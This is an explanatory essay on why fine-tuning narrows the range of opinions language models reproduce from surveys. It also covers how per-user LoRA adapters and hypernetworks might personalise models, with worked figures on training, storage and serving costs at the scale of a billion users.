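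The setting was the same before and after fine-tuning, so fine-tuning changed which options ranked highest. Some of the variety in the earlier answers may have been noise, since the models gave the most common human answer only 39 to 42 per cent of the time before fine-tuning.

*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) tested decoding and used far more data, with 100,000 respondent-question pairs from 12 countries. Ziaei trained the models on 15 survey questions and tested them on six others. The personas were also richer, with details such as whether the person respects authority and trusts strangers. Ziaei divided the standard deviation of a model's answers by that of the human answers, so a ratio of 1 means the model's answers vary as much as people's, and 0 means they don't vary.

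| Model | Correct, % | Spread | Wasserstein distance, in scale points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, base model | 50.3 | 1.22 | 0.52 |
| Tulu 3 70B (Llama after instruction tuning) | 51.2 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Tulu 3 70B after preference training | 49.7 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| The same, then preference training on the survey | 57.9 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 38.4 | 0.73 | 1.01 |
| The same, fine-tuned on survey answers | 52.9 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
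| The same, with preference training on the survey | 53.0 | 0.62 | 0.73 |

Always giving each question's most common answer would score 52.6 per cent, so the two survey-trained Qwen models did no better than a fixed list of six answers. In the Llama family, much of the loss of variety in answers happened before any survey training. Ordinary instruction tuning halved the spread and added less than one point of accuracy. A developer who fine-tunes a finished chatbot therefore starts with a model whose answers already vary less.

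Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 barely increased the spread, from 0.50 to 0.51 in the survey-trained Tulu model and from 0.62 to 0.65 in the Qwen model with preference training. In both models, the probabilities themselves had collapsed onto a narrow range of answers.

Their training method may explain why. Both used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. Here the preferred answer was the respondent's own, and the rejected one came from someone with a contrasting background. When yes is the preferred answer, the loss is

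−log σ(β[log(p(yes)/p₀(yes)) − log(p(no)/p₀(no))]),

where p₀ is the model before training, p the model in training, β a constant that controls how far p may move from p₀, and σ the same function as in AceGPT's reward model. Suppose the model starts at 50/50 and yes is the preferred answer in 60 per cent of the pairs. The average loss is lowest when

β log(p(yes)/p(no)) = log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.405.

With β at 0.1, a common setting, the odds become about 58 to 1, so a population split 60/40 produces a model that answers yes 98 per cent of the time. In practice, training rarely reaches this minimum, but it moves the model towards it.

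Fine-tuning on individual answers has no such push, and it reduced Qwen's spread less than DPO did (0.05 against 0.11). Ziaei tried higher temperatures only on the models trained with DPO, so decoding may still account for a good part of the collapse in *Aligned but Flattened*, which did not use DPO. The small dataset probably made the collapse worse. With 20 people per country, a model can easily learn which answer is common, but it sees few examples of how a Tajik widow differs from an Australian student. More data would not remove the problem, since Ziaei's models lost spread even with 100,000 examples.

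The loss also varied widely between countries. The survey-trained Tulu model kept 70 to 87 per cent of the spread in people's answers in Western, rich and democratic countries, but only 11 per cent in Nigeria. A researcher who used it to simulate a Nigerian survey would find far more agreement than real respondents show.

### The low-rank explanation

Zhang and colleagues suggest a deeper cause, which they call low-rank simplicity bias. Neural networks tend to find solutions that use few independent directions among their activations. On this account, the original training has already taken up most of the available directions, so fine-tuning has to fit 14 cultures into the narrow space that is left. The most common patterns win and the rest disappear. (This is separate from the rank of a LoRA adapter, which the developer chooses.)

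To test the idea, they recorded the 100 most active neurons in each layer for every question and combined these into one set per model. In most cases, less than 10 per cent of a model's original set remained after fine-tuning. The set of newly active neurons was usually less than half the size of the original set, and in Qwen 2.5 only about a quarter.

This is weak evidence for the explanation. A count of active neurons is only a rough stand-in for rank. Answering almost every question the same way for everyone may also cause a model to use fewer neurons, so the narrow set could be a result of flattening rather than its cause. The researchers did not compare their models with ones fine-tuned on unrelated data, which might show a similar change. A narrow space also doesn't have to erase national differences, since the Inglehart–Welzel map separates countries with just two dimensions. Zhang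 and colleagues say their analysis is not a rigorous causal test.

### A correction that moves the error

Fine-tuning can also improve a model's fit with one group and worsen its fit with another. Czolgowski and Iyasele asked three models how important God is in a person's life, on a scale from 1 to 10. The models answered as 63 personas from the United States, China and Slovakia. Slovakia stood in for Poland because the seventh wave of the survey has no Polish data. The table gives the normalised Wasserstein distance between the models' answers and the human answers.

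| Model | China | Slovakia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik 11B (Poland) | 0.173 | 0.249 | 0.288 |
| Gemma 3 12B (United States) | 0.199 | 0.306 | 0.293 |
| Qwen3 4B (China) | 0.436 | 0.286 | 0.348 |

No model came closest to its own country, and Qwen did worst of all on China. More than half of the Chinese respondents chose 1, while Qwen mostly answered 7 or 8.

Czolgowski and Iyasele then fine-tuned Bielik for the five personas it matched worst, all of them Americans between 18 and 64. They used each group's most common answers to 236 questions unrelated to religion. Training on the 1,180 pairs took less than 14 minutes on one GPU. On the question about God, the distance for these five personas fell by an average of 16.8 per cent, and all five improved.

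Since the training data left out religion, the researchers conclude that the adapter had learned American response patterns that carry over to new questions. But the results for the other personas suggest that Bielik had simply started giving higher numbers for almost everyone. The distance fell by 10.4 per cent for Slovak personas, because Slovaks are about as religious as Americans, but rose by 50.2 per cent for Chinese personas. The five worst-matched personas were now all Chinese and aged 50 or over. For Chinese men over 65 with little schooling, the distance more than tripled.

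The average for the 58 personas not used in training barely changed because gains and losses largely cancelled out. A developer who looked only at that average would have concluded that the correction was harmless.

An operator could avoid worsening the model's match with the Chinese personas by loading the adapter only for American users. But the match with the 12 American personas that were not in the training data also got slightly worse on average, so the adapter didn't reliably help even with other Americans. The same method failed on Qwen, whose distance from the five Chinese target personas rose by 13.9 per cent after training on Chinese answers, although the increase was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. All these results come from one question with one wording, and a model's answers to such questions can change with the format.

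### Training on the whole distribution

A more promising approach is to train on the percentages themselves. *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025) describes one way to do it. The prompt describes a group of people and asks a survey question, and each option has a label, such as a number from 1 to 5. If tᵢ is the model's raw score for the label of option i, its predicted share for that option is

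Pᵢ = exp(tᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(tⱼ).

Training then reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence between these shares and the survey's. AI Singapore used the same measure for distillation, but here the survey replaces the teacher model. If a population is split 60/40, a model that predicts 60/40 has a loss of zero, while one that predicts 98/2 has a loss of 0.42, so training now corrects flattening.

*Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions* (2025) reports that training on response distributions brought models 32 to 46 per cent closer to the human answers than the best earlier methods, measured by Wasserstein distance. That is a large gain, but it doesn't prove that the models kept the full spread of human answers. In Ziaei's experiment, survey training reduced the Tulu model's distance to the human answers from 0.69 to 0.55, but the spread of its answers also fell,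 from 0.64 to 0.50, as they moved closer to the centre of human opinion and bunched together there. Researchers who claim to have prevented flattening therefore need to report the spread separately.

How the model learns from the distribution also matters. Ziaei trained the Qwen model using reinforcement learning, with a reward based on the human distribution. Accuracy rose by 9.1 points, but the spread fell from 0.73 to 0.21, the worst collapse in the study. The reward may have been too indirect, because the model received it through single sampled answers, whereas the divergence compares the probabilities of all the options at once.

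Ziaei had more success mixing the survey-trained model's answers with those of an unaligned model. On held-out data, this raised the spread from 0.51 to 0.62 and slightly reduced the distance. For Nigeria, the spread of the mixed answers was still only 36 per cent of the spread of the human answers.

Developers can also supply the variety through the prompt, without fine-tuning. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) wrote persona descriptions from people's survey answers about core values. They sampled these personas to match the target population, combined the model's answers and then adjusted their diversity. They report that the answers varied about as much as human answers do, and that the largest improvements were for populations that models usually represent badly. The method can't replace surveys,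 because it needs survey data on the population's values.

These methods suit researchers who want to simulate a survey or developers who want to check a model against one. They are less obviously useful for a chatbot that gives advice, because matching the percentages on a multiple-choice question is a different task from writing a reply. A model could correctly predict that 8 per cent of Germans would choose "disagree strongly" and still tell every German daughter who asks for advice that she ought to move home.

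## The case for separate weights for each user

Fine-tuning one model on a whole population's answers tends to erase minority views. If each person has their own adapter, other people's answers don't outweigh theirs during fine-tuning. It then matters much less if the model always gives the same answer to a question, because one person's answers usually vary less than a population's.

The main argument for separate weights for each user is that people can't write down everything that guides their choices. The daughter could put "family matters a lot to me" in a user profile. She would find it harder to explain that she'd give up a holiday, but not a promotion, for her father, or that she always asks first what her brother could do. Hundreds of her past messages may show these patterns, and a model trained on them could learn the patterns without anyone having to describe them.

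An adapter also takes up no room in the prompt, which leaves space for the father's medical letters, and her history can stay with her. Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) argue in *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning* that users should own their adapters and plug them into a base model, so they don't have to send their history to a provider. *A Survey of Personalized Large Language Models* (2025) traces personal adapters to UserAdapter, a 2021 method that trained a short list of numbers for each user and left the model frozen.

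### Training on one person's history

Tan, Zeng and colleagues call their method OPPU, for One PEFT Per User. (PEFT, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning, is the family of methods that includes LoRA.) The developer first fine-tunes a base model, here Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, on other people's examples of a task. The model can then produce film tags or headlines, but it has no information about the user. Next, the developer freezes the weights and trains a new adapter on one user's history. Each past item is a training example. For a film, training makes the tag this user chose more probable given the film's description. If the history isn't in the form of the task, for example because it contains only old tweets, the developer trains the adapter to predict the next word in them.

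The researchers tested OPPU on seven tasks from LaMP, a public benchmark for personalised language models. For each task, they picked the 100 users with the longest histories. The text-generation tasks were scored with ROUGE-1, which measures how many words the model's text shares with the text the user wrote, here on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Task | Past items per user, average | Measure | No personal adapter | OPPU |
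|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two papers the user cited | 318 | % correct | 65.9 | 68.3 |
| Category of a news article | 220 | % correct | 78.7 | 81.0 |
| Tag for a film | 56 | % correct | 47.8 | 60.0 |
| Stars that go with a product review | 960 | average error | 0.223 | 0.179 |
| News headline | 270 | ROUGE-1 | 18.6 | 19.1 |
| Title of a research paper | 443 | ROUGE-1 | 47.6 | 51.9 |
| Paraphrase of a tweet | 121 | ROUGE-1 | 52.7 | 53.9 |

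Every task improved, but by very different amounts. Film tagging gained 12 points even though its users had the shortest histories, which suggests that the kind of habit matters at least as much as the amount of data. For example, an adapter can easily learn that someone often tags films "based on a book".

The adapters of different users also resembled one another, with cosine similarities mostly between 0.4 and 0.7. Each adapter probably learned some things that were not specific to its user, though the similarity could also come from starting the adapters with the same random numbers.

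### Assembling an adapter from other people's

OPPU is slow. *Personalized Pieces* (Tan, Liu and Jiang, 2024) reports that training one user's adapter for the product-rating task took about 20 minutes on a single graphics card. The paper's alternative, PER-PCS, trains adapters for only a few people and reuses parts of them for everyone else.

In PER-PCS, the developer sorts users into 50 groups by the content of their histories and asks the most active person in each group to share an adapter. The developer treats each layer's pair of LoRA matrices, B and A, as a separate piece and gives each piece a gate, a list of numbers g. The developer then trains the gate for about 50 more steps on the sharer's history to identify which activations the piece is useful for.

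To build an adapter for a new user, the developer runs that person's history through the model. At each layer, every piece gets a score, which is the cosine similarity between its gate and the activations, added up over the words of the text. The highest-scoring pieces then make up the user's adapter for that layer:

ΔW = Σ w_s B_s A_s,

where w_s is the weight of the piece from sharer s, and the weights sum to 1. The daughter might get 60 per cent of one sharer's piece and 40 per cent of another's at one layer, and quite different people's pieces at the next. None of this requires training on her data, and it takes about a seventh of the time OPPU needs.

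The test covered six LaMP tasks, each with 100 randomly chosen users, who were more typical than OPPU's heavy users. Accuracy in film tagging rose from 34.0 to 41.0 per cent, against 46.3 for OPPU. Headline scores on ROUGE-1 rose from 17.5 to 19.3, the same as with OPPU. The average error in product ratings fell from 0.645 of a star to 0.262, also the same as with OPPU. Both methods probably taught the model mostly how ratings work in general, because adapters that had mainly captured each person's way of giving stars would be unlikely to produce the same average error.

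### Generating an adapter in one pass

Newer methods use a hypernetwork, a neural network whose output is the weights of another network. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork*, present one called Profile-to-PEFT. The base model first writes a summary of the user's habits from their history. The developer adds the two past items most relevant to the current request, and a second model turns this text into a list of numbers, e. For each place in the base model that needs an adapter, the hypernetwork f then produces the two matrices:

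(A, B) = f(e, type of matrix, layer).

During training, the hypernetwork generates an adapter from a user's earlier history, and the developer checks how well the adapted model predicts what that user wrote or chose later. The developer then uses the errors to correct the hypernetwork, not the adapter. After training on thousands of users, the hypernetwork can produce an adapter for a new user in 0.57 seconds. OPPU took 20.44 seconds per user in the same comparison. That is far less than the 20 minutes it took in 2024, probably because the chips were faster and the histories shorter.

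The tests used Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters and all the LaMP tasks above, plus three that require writing longer texts. Each task had 32 to 200 test users, none of whom were in the hypernetwork's training data.

| Measure | No adapter | One adapter for everyone | OPPU | Profile-to-PEFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, % correct | 50.5 | 52.2 | 56.8 | 58.0 |
| Writing, ROUGE-1 | 28.7 | 29.5 | 30.1 | 32.2 |
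| Product rating, average error | 0.452 | 0.398 | 0.281 | 0.383 |

Profile-to-PEFT did better than OPPU on average in classification and writing, but clearly worse in rating. The comparison may favor Profile-to-PEFT, because its hypernetwork had learned from thousands of people, while OPPU's adapters apparently started from the plain model here, without the first stage in which the model learns the task from other people.

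The method also weakens the argument about habits that nobody can put into words. Most of the hypernetwork's information about a user comes from a written summary. In a test on users unlike those in training, classification accuracy was 56.2 per cent with the summary alone, 53.8 per cent with the retrieved items alone, and 58.1 per cent with both. A habit that appears in neither the summary nor the two retrieved items can't affect the adapter.

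A Google team avoids the written summary. Augenstein, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization*, describe a hypernetwork that runs on a phone and takes eight examples of the user's own writing as input. Training an adapter on a phone is impractical, since even a high-end phone has just enough memory to run its language model. This hypernetwork only has to run the model forwards, and it reuses the model already on the phone to turn the examples into a list of numbers. Small networks then reduce that list to 16 numbers for each adapter matrix. One can think of these as the amounts in a recipe. The finished matrix is roughly

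c₁M₁ + c₂M₂ + … + c₁₆M₁₆,

where the patterns M are the same for all users and only the amounts c are personal.

For each task, the team trained the system on 9,682 to 14,745 people and tested it on different people: 512 who wrote Amazon reviews, 640 who wrote Reddit posts and 2,496 who wrote research papers. The table shows ROUGE-1 scores for Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters and the larger of the two adapter sizes.

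| Task | No adapter | One adapter for everyone | Trained on the user | Hypernetwork | Users better off than with the common adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 23.12 | 33.41 | 33.51 | 34.79 | 87% |
| Reddit posts | 22.91 | 26.86 | 26.94 | 28.23 | 83% |
| Paper titles | 5.43 | 41.85 | 41.91 | 42.29 | 53% |

The hypernetwork had the highest score in 11 of the 12 combinations of task, model and adapter size. This is the best current evidence for personal adapters when user histories are short, although the competing method that trained on each user's data ran for only two training steps. Profile-to-PEFT and Google's system can't be ranked against each other because the teams used different models and test users.

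### How much of the gain is personal

For reviews, a single adapter shared by everyone added more than 10 points, and making it personal added another 1.4. A developer who compares a personal adapter only with the unadapted model will therefore credit personalisation with a gain that mostly comes from learning the task.

Profile-to-PEFT shows the same thing in another way. When the hypernetwork received a random profile instead of the user's own, the rating error rose only from 0.258 to 0.276, compared with 0.465 for the unadapted model. About nine-tenths of the improvement therefore did not depend on the user's own profile. With a random profile, roughly four-fifths of the improvement remained in classification but only about a third in writing, so personal information seems to matter most in writing.

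Matching the adapter to the user does matter, though. When Augenstein and colleagues gave each reviewer an adapter made from a different reviewer's examples, the score fell to 33.10, below that of the common adapter. The size of the effect depends on the measure. The team also calculated the probability each model assigned to the words people had actually written. On this measure, the hypernetwork improved on the common adapter for only 5 per cent of the Reddit users. A version trained with a different method did so for 91 per cent, but its ROUGE-1 score was about half a point lower.

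### Style is not values

The four papers use 12 tasks between them. None covers what a user thinks is right or how the user would decide a moral or political question. In the news task, "politics" and "religion" are categories for filing articles. The citation task concerns research interests, and in the rating task the model is given a review and predicts its star rating.

The Empathetic Conversations dataset comes closer. In it, people read a news article and write a short essay about their thoughts and feelings. Profile-to-PEFT used GPT-4o to judge how well the model's essays fitted each person, on a scale from 1 to 5. The essays averaged 2.03 with an adapter and 1.86 without one. Both scores are close to what the scoring guide calls minimal personalisation, and there were only ten test users. The single score also covered tone and personal details, so a higher score doesn't necessarily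 mean a closer match with a person's values.

A gain in style therefore doesn't show that the adapter has learned a user's values. Style is present in nearly every sentence a person writes, so a few reviews reveal much of it, but the daughter's view of what she owes her father may appear in only three messages out of a thousand. Getting that view wrong would barely lower the adapter's ROUGE score. For example, "She should move home" scores 89 out of 100 against "She should not move home", which is the opposite advice, because the two sentences share four words.

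A hypernetwork could even produce an adapter that matches a user's tone but not her opinions. If people who write like the daughter mostly put family first, the adapter may give her their opinion in her own tone. She might then find the advice more convincing than if it were written in a neutral tone, and have more trouble noticing that the opinion isn't hers.

Adapters may still be able to hold values, because training works the same way whether the examples contain film tags or moral decisions. But someone has to test this, for instance by training adapters on a few hundred people's choices in one set of dilemmas and using them to predict the same people's choices in another. The test would need people who write alike but decide differently, since otherwise the adapters could predict choices from writing style.

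### Short histories and changing minds

New and occasional users often have fewer than ten interactions to learn from, as Du and colleagues point out, and their preferences can change within days or even hours. OPPU's main test used people with dozens to hundreds of past items.

Small samples are a serious problem for values. Suppose a woman sides with her family in 60 per cent of difficult decisions. If a developer sees only five of them, there is a 32 per cent chance that she went against her family in most of those five. With 50 decisions, the chance is about 6 per cent. An adapter makes this worse because it has so many weights to set. Even the smallest one in Google's experiments has 630,272, and countless combinations of them would fit the same eight reviews. Training may settle on a combination that reflects a coincidence, such as all eight reviews being about shoes.

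*PLUME* (2026) reports that adapters trained separately for each user often overfit in this way or give unstable results, because some users have far more and better data than others. *Do Implicit Personalization and Explicit Styles Conflict?* (2026) tested OPPU only without style instructions, because its adapters fitted the user's past style so tightly that the model stopped responding to requests for a different one. A daughter who normally writes jokey messages would notice this when she needed a formal letter to her employer. If the same thing happened with values, she could get a weak argument when she asked for the case against moving home.

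Evidence on how results vary with the length of a user's history is limited, but it supports the same conclusion. The OPPU study sampled 20 users at each level of activity. Adapters combined with retrieved history beat the alternatives at every level, and their lead grew with longer histories. The PER-PCS study sampled ten users per level. Borrowed pieces did relatively better than OPPU for users with fewer than 20 items, and about equally well above that. Profile-to-PEFT performed close to OPPU at all lengths.

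Sharing helps because it replaces missing data with data from similar people. When a user had only eight reviews, training on them added 0.1 points to the common adapter's score, while the hypernetwork, which had learned from 14,745 other reviewers, added 1.4. The variety of those people seems to matter more than their number. Profile-to-PEFT improved steadily as its training users came from a wider variety of groups, but adding more users hardly helped.

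Some developers no longer give each user a separate adapter. *CARD* (2026) describes a move towards adapting models to groups of users. In *SimGuide* (2026), adapters for types of situation raised a related word-overlap score by 0.214, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.187 for ten adapters that were each for one user. The users were synthetic, so the result is weak evidence about real people. *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (2026) uses a small set of reusable adapters in contrasting pairs, and a program called a router selects the ones that fit the user's request. A pair could represent family duty and independence, but two people for whom the router selected the same adapters would get the same model.

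Researchers have studied changing preferences less than scarce data. The OPPU study tests "behaviour shift" by training the adapter only on the 100 past items least similar to the current request. Accuracy on citations didn't suffer, but the gain over the unpersonalised model shrank from 4.3 points to 1.7 for paper titles and from 1.2 to 0.1 for tweets. This shows how an adapter handles unfamiliar requests, but the users had not changed their minds. The daughter may have changed hers in the week of her father's stroke. An adapter trained on her messages from the previous year would still give her career the weight it had then. A hypernetwork can make a new adapter in under a second, but given eight old examples or a summary of ten years of messages, it would make much the same adapter as before.

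Sharing also works worst for people with unusual views, who arguably have the most to gain from a model of their own. Augenstein and colleagues acknowledge that their hypernetwork relies on new users resembling those in its training data, or falling between them, and that it would underserve an "iconoclastic" user. Profile-to-PEFT still helped the users least like its training population, raising their classification score from 53.2 to 58.1 per cent, but those users were unusual in their writing style or topics, not necessarily in their morals. For someone with a rare combination of values, only training on her own decisions is likely to work, and she would need to have recorded many of them.

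## What a model for every user would cost

If capturing an unusual user's values requires training on her own decisions, a company that wants to serve everyone equally well has to train an adapter for each person. The rough cost estimate below assumes 1.2 billion users and a model with the shape of Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has about 8 billion weights. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in Engadget's *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026). Figures without a source are calculated from the model's dimensions and the chip's specified speed, so real costs could easily be several times higher.

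### Storage

At 16 bits, each weight takes two bytes, so a full copy of the model takes 16 GB.

The size of an adapter depends on its rank and on which matrices it changes. A small one might have rank 8 and change only the query and value matrices, two of the seven large matrices in each of the model's 32 layers. The query matrix turns 4,096 numbers into 4,096, and the value matrix turns 4,096 into 1,024. With r(d_in + d_out) weights for each matrix, one layer needs

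8 × (4,096 + 4,096) + 8 × (4,096 + 1,024) = 106,496 weights.

The 32 layers together need 3.4 million weights, or 6.8 MB. A large adapter, with rank 64 on all seven matrices, has 5,242,880 weights per layer and takes 336 MB in total. A steering vector for one layer is 4,096 numbers, or 8 KB, and a user profile of 500 tokens is about 2 KB of text.

The yearly bills in the table assume a storage price of 2 cents per gigabyte per month and no backups.

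| Stored for each user | Size | 1.2 billion users | Storage per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full copy of the model | 16 GB | 19 exabytes | $4.6 billion |
| Large adapter | 336 MB | 400 petabytes | $97 million |
| Small adapter | 6.8 MB | 8 petabytes | $2 million |
| One steering vector | 8 KB | 10 terabytes | $2,400 |
| Text profile | 2 KB | 2.4 terabytes | $600 |

A free service cannot afford a full copy of the model for every user, but storing small adapters costs less than a fifth of a cent per user per year.

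Steering can take more space than an adapter. An operator might keep a pair of vectors for each of a user's past choices, one for the option she took and one for the option she rejected, and combine the relevant pairs for each new request. A pair takes 16 KB, so steering takes as much space as the small adapter at 416 pairs, and more than twice as much at 1,000 pairs (16 MB).

### Training

A model does about two operations per weight for each token it reads, a multiplication and an addition. In training, it also has to pass the error back through the layers, which takes about two more. Full fine-tuning needs another two to work out how every weight should change, but LoRA freezes nearly all the weights and skips most of that work. Training an adapter therefore takes about

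4 × parameters × tokens.

One training pass through a user's history of 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, takes 4 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁵ = 3.2 × 10¹⁵ operations. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If training achieves 40 per cent of that speed, the pass takes 8 seconds.

EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives two prices for mid-October. Completed rentals averaged $2.74 per chip-hour on an index weighted towards larger deals, while the median advertised price was $3.53. At $2.74, one adapter costs 0.6 cents to train. Training all 1.2 billion would take 2.7 million chip-hours, or a week on 16,000 chips, and cost $7.4 million. At the advertised price, the total would be $9.5 million. The October 2026 update of IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025) lists prepaid blocks from Amazon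 at $5.97 per chip-hour, which would raise the total to about $16 million.

Actual training runs have been slower. At OPPU's 20 seconds or 20 minutes per user, training adapters for everyone on rented H100s would cost $19 million or $1.1 billion. The range is wide partly because one person's history is a small training job that often leaves much of a chip idle, so an operator would have to train many adapters together to get near 8 seconds per user.

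The next table applies the same arithmetic to Meta's larger models.

| Model shape | Small adapter | All small adapters | Training one, in chip time | Training all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 6.8 MB | 8 petabytes | 8 seconds | $7.4 million |
| Llama 3 70B | 33 MB | 39 petabytes | 71 seconds | $65 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 101 MB | 121 petabytes | 410 seconds | $374 million |

The training cost is about fifty times as high for the largest model as for the smallest, but the adapter is only fifteen times as large, because an adapter's size depends on the sum of each matrix's dimensions rather than their product.

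The obvious alternative is to put a profile of the user in the prompt. Reading a 500-token profile takes 2 × (8 × 10⁹) × 500 = 8 × 10¹² operations, so training the adapter takes as much computation as reading the profile in 400 requests. Someone who sends three messages a day would send that many in about four and a half months. If using the adapter adds no computation, it saves computation overall for regular users, but not for people who rarely come back.

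### Serving many adapters on one base model

A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read all the weights from its memory. Reading them for one user would leave most of the chip's computing power idle, so operators handle many requests in one batch and read the weights once for all of them. Users with their own full copies of the model can't share a batch. In *S-LoRA*, Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2023) tried running merged copies of a 7-billion-parameter model side by side on one 80 GB chip. With five copies, the chip answered 2.04 requests a second, but with 100 it ran out of memory.

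Keeping the adapters separate solves most of this problem. Since (W + BA)x = Wx + BAx, the chip can compute Wx for the whole batch at once and then add each user's own BAx. Computing BAx is a tiny fraction of the arithmetic, but the hardware does it inefficiently because, as *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) explains, the users' different matrices don't fit into the single large multiplication that makes batching fast.

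Punica, another system from 2023, addressed this with specialised kernels, small programs that run on the chip. *Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* (2026) describes the technique as "segmented gather matrix-vector multiplication". The kernel collects the adapter each request needs and processes the requests together rather than one user at a time.

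Sheng and colleagues modified an early version of these kernels and added a way to manage memory. Their system, S-LoRA, keeps all the adapters in the server's main memory and copies to the chip only those the current batch needs. While the chip works on one batch, the system checks the queue and fetches adapters for the next.

Adapters then compete for memory with the KV cache, the intermediate results that a model keeps for the text it has already processed. The space each takes up changes constantly, which would soon leave unusable gaps in memory. S-LoRA therefore divides the memory into equal pages, each of which holds one vector of the model's hidden size. An adapter matrix of rank 8 fills eight pages, and so does a cached tensor for eight tokens. The pages don't have to be next to each other, so an adapter can use whatever space a finished conversation leaves.

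The table shows how many requests per second a 7-billion-parameter Llama answered on one A100, an older Nvidia chip. PEFT here is Hugging Face's standard library, which handled one adapter at a time.

| Adapters | S-LoRA, rank 8 | S-LoRA, ranks 8 to 64 | PEFT, rank 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.05 | 7.48 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 7.99 | 7.29 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 7.64 | 6.69 | not tested |
| 2,000 | 7.61 | 6.71 | not tested |

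S-LoRA lost only 5 per cent of its speed at rank 8, and 10 per cent with mixed ranks, when the number of adapters rose from 5 to 2,000. Adapters that nobody is using stay in main memory and don't slow the chip down. The largest server in the study had 670 GB of main memory, enough for about 98,000 of the small adapters in the worked example or 2,000 of the large ones. An operator could keep any others on disk until their owners log in.

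However, the test traffic was easier to handle than a personal service's would be. Sheng and colleagues made some adapters far more popular than others, so requests in the same batch could often share one. If each person had their own adapter, almost every request in a batch would need a different one. Some newer systems keep popular adapters ready on the chip, but that also helps little if each adapter has only one user.

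### What happens when adapters are rarely shared

In *LoRazor*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much a batch slows down as its requests use more adapters. They used H100 chips and a September 2026 release of vLLM, a widely used serving program whose kernels derive from Punica's. When they raised the number of different adapters in a batch of 256 requests from 8 to 128, the time needed to write one more token for every request rose from 21.9 to 48.8 milliseconds on a 3-billion-parameter Llama, and from 35.7 to 80.0 milliseconds on Mistral 7B. Even with 128 adapters, there were two requests for each one, so a batch from 256 users with an adapter each might be slower still.

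The delay comes largely from wasted work. The chip processes requests in blocks of, for example, 16. An adapter with 10 requests needs one block, but vLLM sets aside 16, enough for the entire batch of 256 requests. The other 15 blocks start and stop without processing any requests. LoRazor instead matches the number of blocks to the largest group of requests that share an adapter, and handles small and large groups separately. With 128 adapters, this made serving 2.33 times as fast as with vLLM on Llama and 2.44 times as fast on Mistral. LoRazor still does all the adapters' calculations, so it shouldn't affect the answers.

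LoRazor's other technique does affect them, because it applies the adapter only while the model processes the request and generates the first part of the reply. The base model generates the rest. Together, the two techniques made serving up to 3.02 times as fast and lowered accuracy by an average of 1.8 percentage points.

Dropping adapters early is a doubtful way to save money on adapters for personal values. LoRazor decides when to drop each adapter using a small predictor, which Li and colleagues trained on 128 requests with known correct answers. Nobody has correct answers for what the stroke patient's daughter should do, and preparing them for every user would cost more than dropping the adapters saved. If her adapter were dropped too soon, the base model might finish the reply with the view of her duty that the adapter was supposed to change. Li and colleagues also tested only four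 kinds of task, including mathematics and medical questions, and made their 128 adapters by copying four.

These measurements undercut the earlier comparison with a profile. On Mistral, the additional 44 milliseconds per step, divided among 256 requests, come to 0.17 milliseconds per token, or 52 milliseconds for a 300-token reply. Reading a 500-token profile takes about 20 milliseconds on the same chip at 40 per cent use. With standard vLLM, an adapter could therefore use more chip time per reply than the profile it replaces, in which case the operator would never recover the cost of training it. LoRazor's better use of blocks removes roughly as much delay as the extra adapters caused, which could make the adapter cheaper again. The comparison is rough, because Li and colleagues' baseline already had eight adapters.

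The adapter does use less memory. In the worked example, each token in the KV cache takes 131 KB, so a 500-token profile occupies 66 MB on the chip during a conversation, about ten times as much as the small adapter.

Large adapters are much harder to serve than small ones. *InfiniLoRA* (2026) notes that existing systems keep adapters on the chip beside the base weights and the KV cache, and that writing replies is harder to manage than reading prompts because batches are larger and reply lengths are unpredictable. An 80 GB chip has 64 GB left after loading the model. If every user has a conversation of 1,000 tokens in progress, that is enough for 488 users without adapters, 464 with small ones and 137 with large ones. Large adapters more than triple the number of chips needed at busy times, which is a bigger problem than their $97 million storage bill.

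### Smaller adapters through sharing

Adapters for the same base model can share most of their content. In the method that Li and colleagues cite as *Compress then Serve*, an operator takes a collection of trained adapters and looks for patterns that many of them use. It stores these shared patterns once, plus a small matrix for each adapter that determines how to combine them:

B_u A_u ≈ U S_u V,

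where U and V are the same for all users and only S_u belongs to user u. If U and V had 64 directions each, S_u would have 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers. The example's 64 adapted matrices would then need 524 KB per user, a thirteenth of the small adapter. Another method, VeRA, starts from random matrices that all adapters share and learns only how strongly to use each part of them.

Google's hypernetwork compresses adapters the most, representing each matrix with 16 numbers. The small adapter has 128 thin matrices, so it would need 2,048 numbers, or 4 KB. A personal adapter would then be half the size of a steering vector, so an operator would have no reason to choose steering to save storage.

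Like hypernetworks, compression on this scale works worst for people with unusual values. The operator could keep full adapters for these people, but it would first have to identify them.

### Retraining and deletion

An adapter works only with the base model it was trained on. Its numbers are corrections to that model's weights, and a new model has different weights even if its matrices are the same size. A company that changed base models twice a year would have to retrain all 1.2 billion adapters each time, while a text profile would carry over unchanged.

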